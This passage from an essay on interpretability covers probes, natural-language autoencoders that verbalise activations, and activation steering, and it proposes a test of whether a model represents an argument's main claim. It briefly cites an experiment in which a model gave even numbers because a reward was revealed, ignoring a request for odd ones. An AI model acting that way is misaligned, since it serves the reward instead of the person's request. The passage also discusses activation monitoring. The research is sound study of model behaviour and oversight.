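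A probe for main claims could fail in the same way. If most of the training passages in favour of publishing were longer than the others, or put their claim in the opening sentence, the probe could predict the claim from length or position. Researchers should therefore report how well such features predict the labels without the model's activations.

### Translating activations into words

A probe can detect only what a researcher trained it to detect. Some newer tools instead describe an activation in ordinary language. The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both parts when the reconstruction is close to the original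 activation.

The descriptions often contained false statements, but they were more reliable about themes than about details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description got the subject right but named a source that the text didn't mention. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

This is mildly encouraging for research on main claims, but a theme in this sense is closer to a topic than to a claim. "Flood defences in small towns" would describe the flood passage equally well if the passage argued against publishing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check statements about the text but not statements about the model's reasoning.

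The verbaliser may also do some of the interpreting itself. Its training began with text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, whose instructions gave "thesis statement just completed" as an example of what to mention. A remark about a thesis might therefore come from this training rather than from the activation.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this problem in two earlier tools. Given access to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, one tool correctly answered 64% of questions such as which currency a country uses, and the other answered 38%. The same model, given only the original text and the question, also answered 64% correctly.

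In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to recover the text from the activations. Using the recovered text, Llama answered most kinds of question about as well as the better tool did using the activations. When the verbaliser had learned facts that the model under study had not, it often gave those facts as the answer.

For the flood passage, a verbaliser might recover enough of the text from the model's internal states to infer the main claim. Its description would then be correct even if the model under study had represented the passage as a story about a baker.

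A good reconstruction doesn't rule this out. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation while being wrong about what the activation does, much as a passport number identifies a person without describing them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar tool whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

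*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests descriptions claim by claim on texts made from templates, so that the true content of every activation is known. This method could work for main claims too, but it tests whether a description is true of the activation, not whether the model uses that information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) let the tool draw on several layers and positions at once and reduced its false claims. The wider input should help with a main claim, which may depend on many sentences. But they also found that long training can make the tool worse at some of the tasks auditors would use it for.

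Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly.

### From decoding to cause

Even a probe with perfect controls shows only that information is present in the activations. Belinkov (2022) warns in *Probing Classifiers* that the model might not use what a probe finds. The activations for the flood passage probably also encode that it mentions a canoe and contains the number eleven, but this wouldn't show that the model treats either detail as the main point.

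To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme. Claude Opus 4.6 read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's own activation:

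new activation = old activation + *α* × (edited reconstruction − original reconstruction)

where *α* sets the strength of the change, after some rescaling. With a strong enough change, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half the time it successfully switched to "mouse" or "house".

This could mean that the model had planned its rhyme and the researchers changed the plan. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so they might simply have made that word more likely. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. A prompt asked for an odd number but also revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change to the activation had less effect. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it seems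 to have changed how the model interpreted the situation. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

Failed interventions are harder to interpret. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the activation at the line break outright, Opus 4.6 still rhymed with "rabbit". The same method worked on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer known to matter for the rhyme. In Opus 4.6, the information may have been in another layer or spread over several words.

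How well a part of a model detects something is also a poor guide to how well it controls behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested individual neurons at both. The neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

### An internal test of the flood passage

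These experiments changed a rhyme and a belief about a reward. To test whether a model has grasped an argument, a researcher would have to change the argument's main claim. The crossed texts are a good place to start. The researcher could train a probe to distinguish passages that argue for publishing from those that argue against it, then test the probe on passages with new details and, ideally, on new subjects such as hospital errors.

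Each crossed text states only one of the two claims, so a probe could succeed by detecting which claim is present, without showing that the model treats it as the main one. Some texts on each side should therefore contain both claims, with the writer answering a council leader who recommends the opposite. The probe would then have to detect which claim the writer supports.

If a probe's training labels come from the texts, it learns to predict what each text argues, but the aim is to find out the model's interpretation. The two differ only when the model is wrong, so its mistakes are the informative cases. If a model's answer is that the passage is about the baker's courage, the probe might show whether the model had represented the writer's claim earlier and left it out of its answer, or had never represented it. A model that makes no mistakes on these passages would need to be tested on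 harder ones.

The researcher can then intervene. She could average the activations for passages that support publishing, do the same for passages with the same details that oppose it, and add the difference to the activations for the flood passage. If the model treats the passage as an argument, the results should look like this:

| Change to the activations | Main claim | Advice on the leaking wall | Who was in the photograph |
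|---|---|---|---|
| From publishing to secrecy | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |
| From baker to pony | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |
| Random, of the same size | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The question about the leaking wall guards against the problem with "mouse". A crude change might only make the model more likely to write words like "secret". If the model advised warning only the wall's engineers, that would suggest it had applied a different claim to a new case. If changing the baker to the pony also changed the main claim, the model would be relying on the details.

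It also matters where the researcher makes the change. Replacing the activation for "publish" in the first layer is almost the same as rewriting the word, so it would show no more than an ordinary edit to the text. Changing only the activations after the claim is a better test of whether the model forms a representation of the claim and uses it later. But the model can still attend to the original sentence, which may weaken the effect. The researcher should therefore try several layers and positions on one set of passages, choose the best combination, and report results only from new passages.
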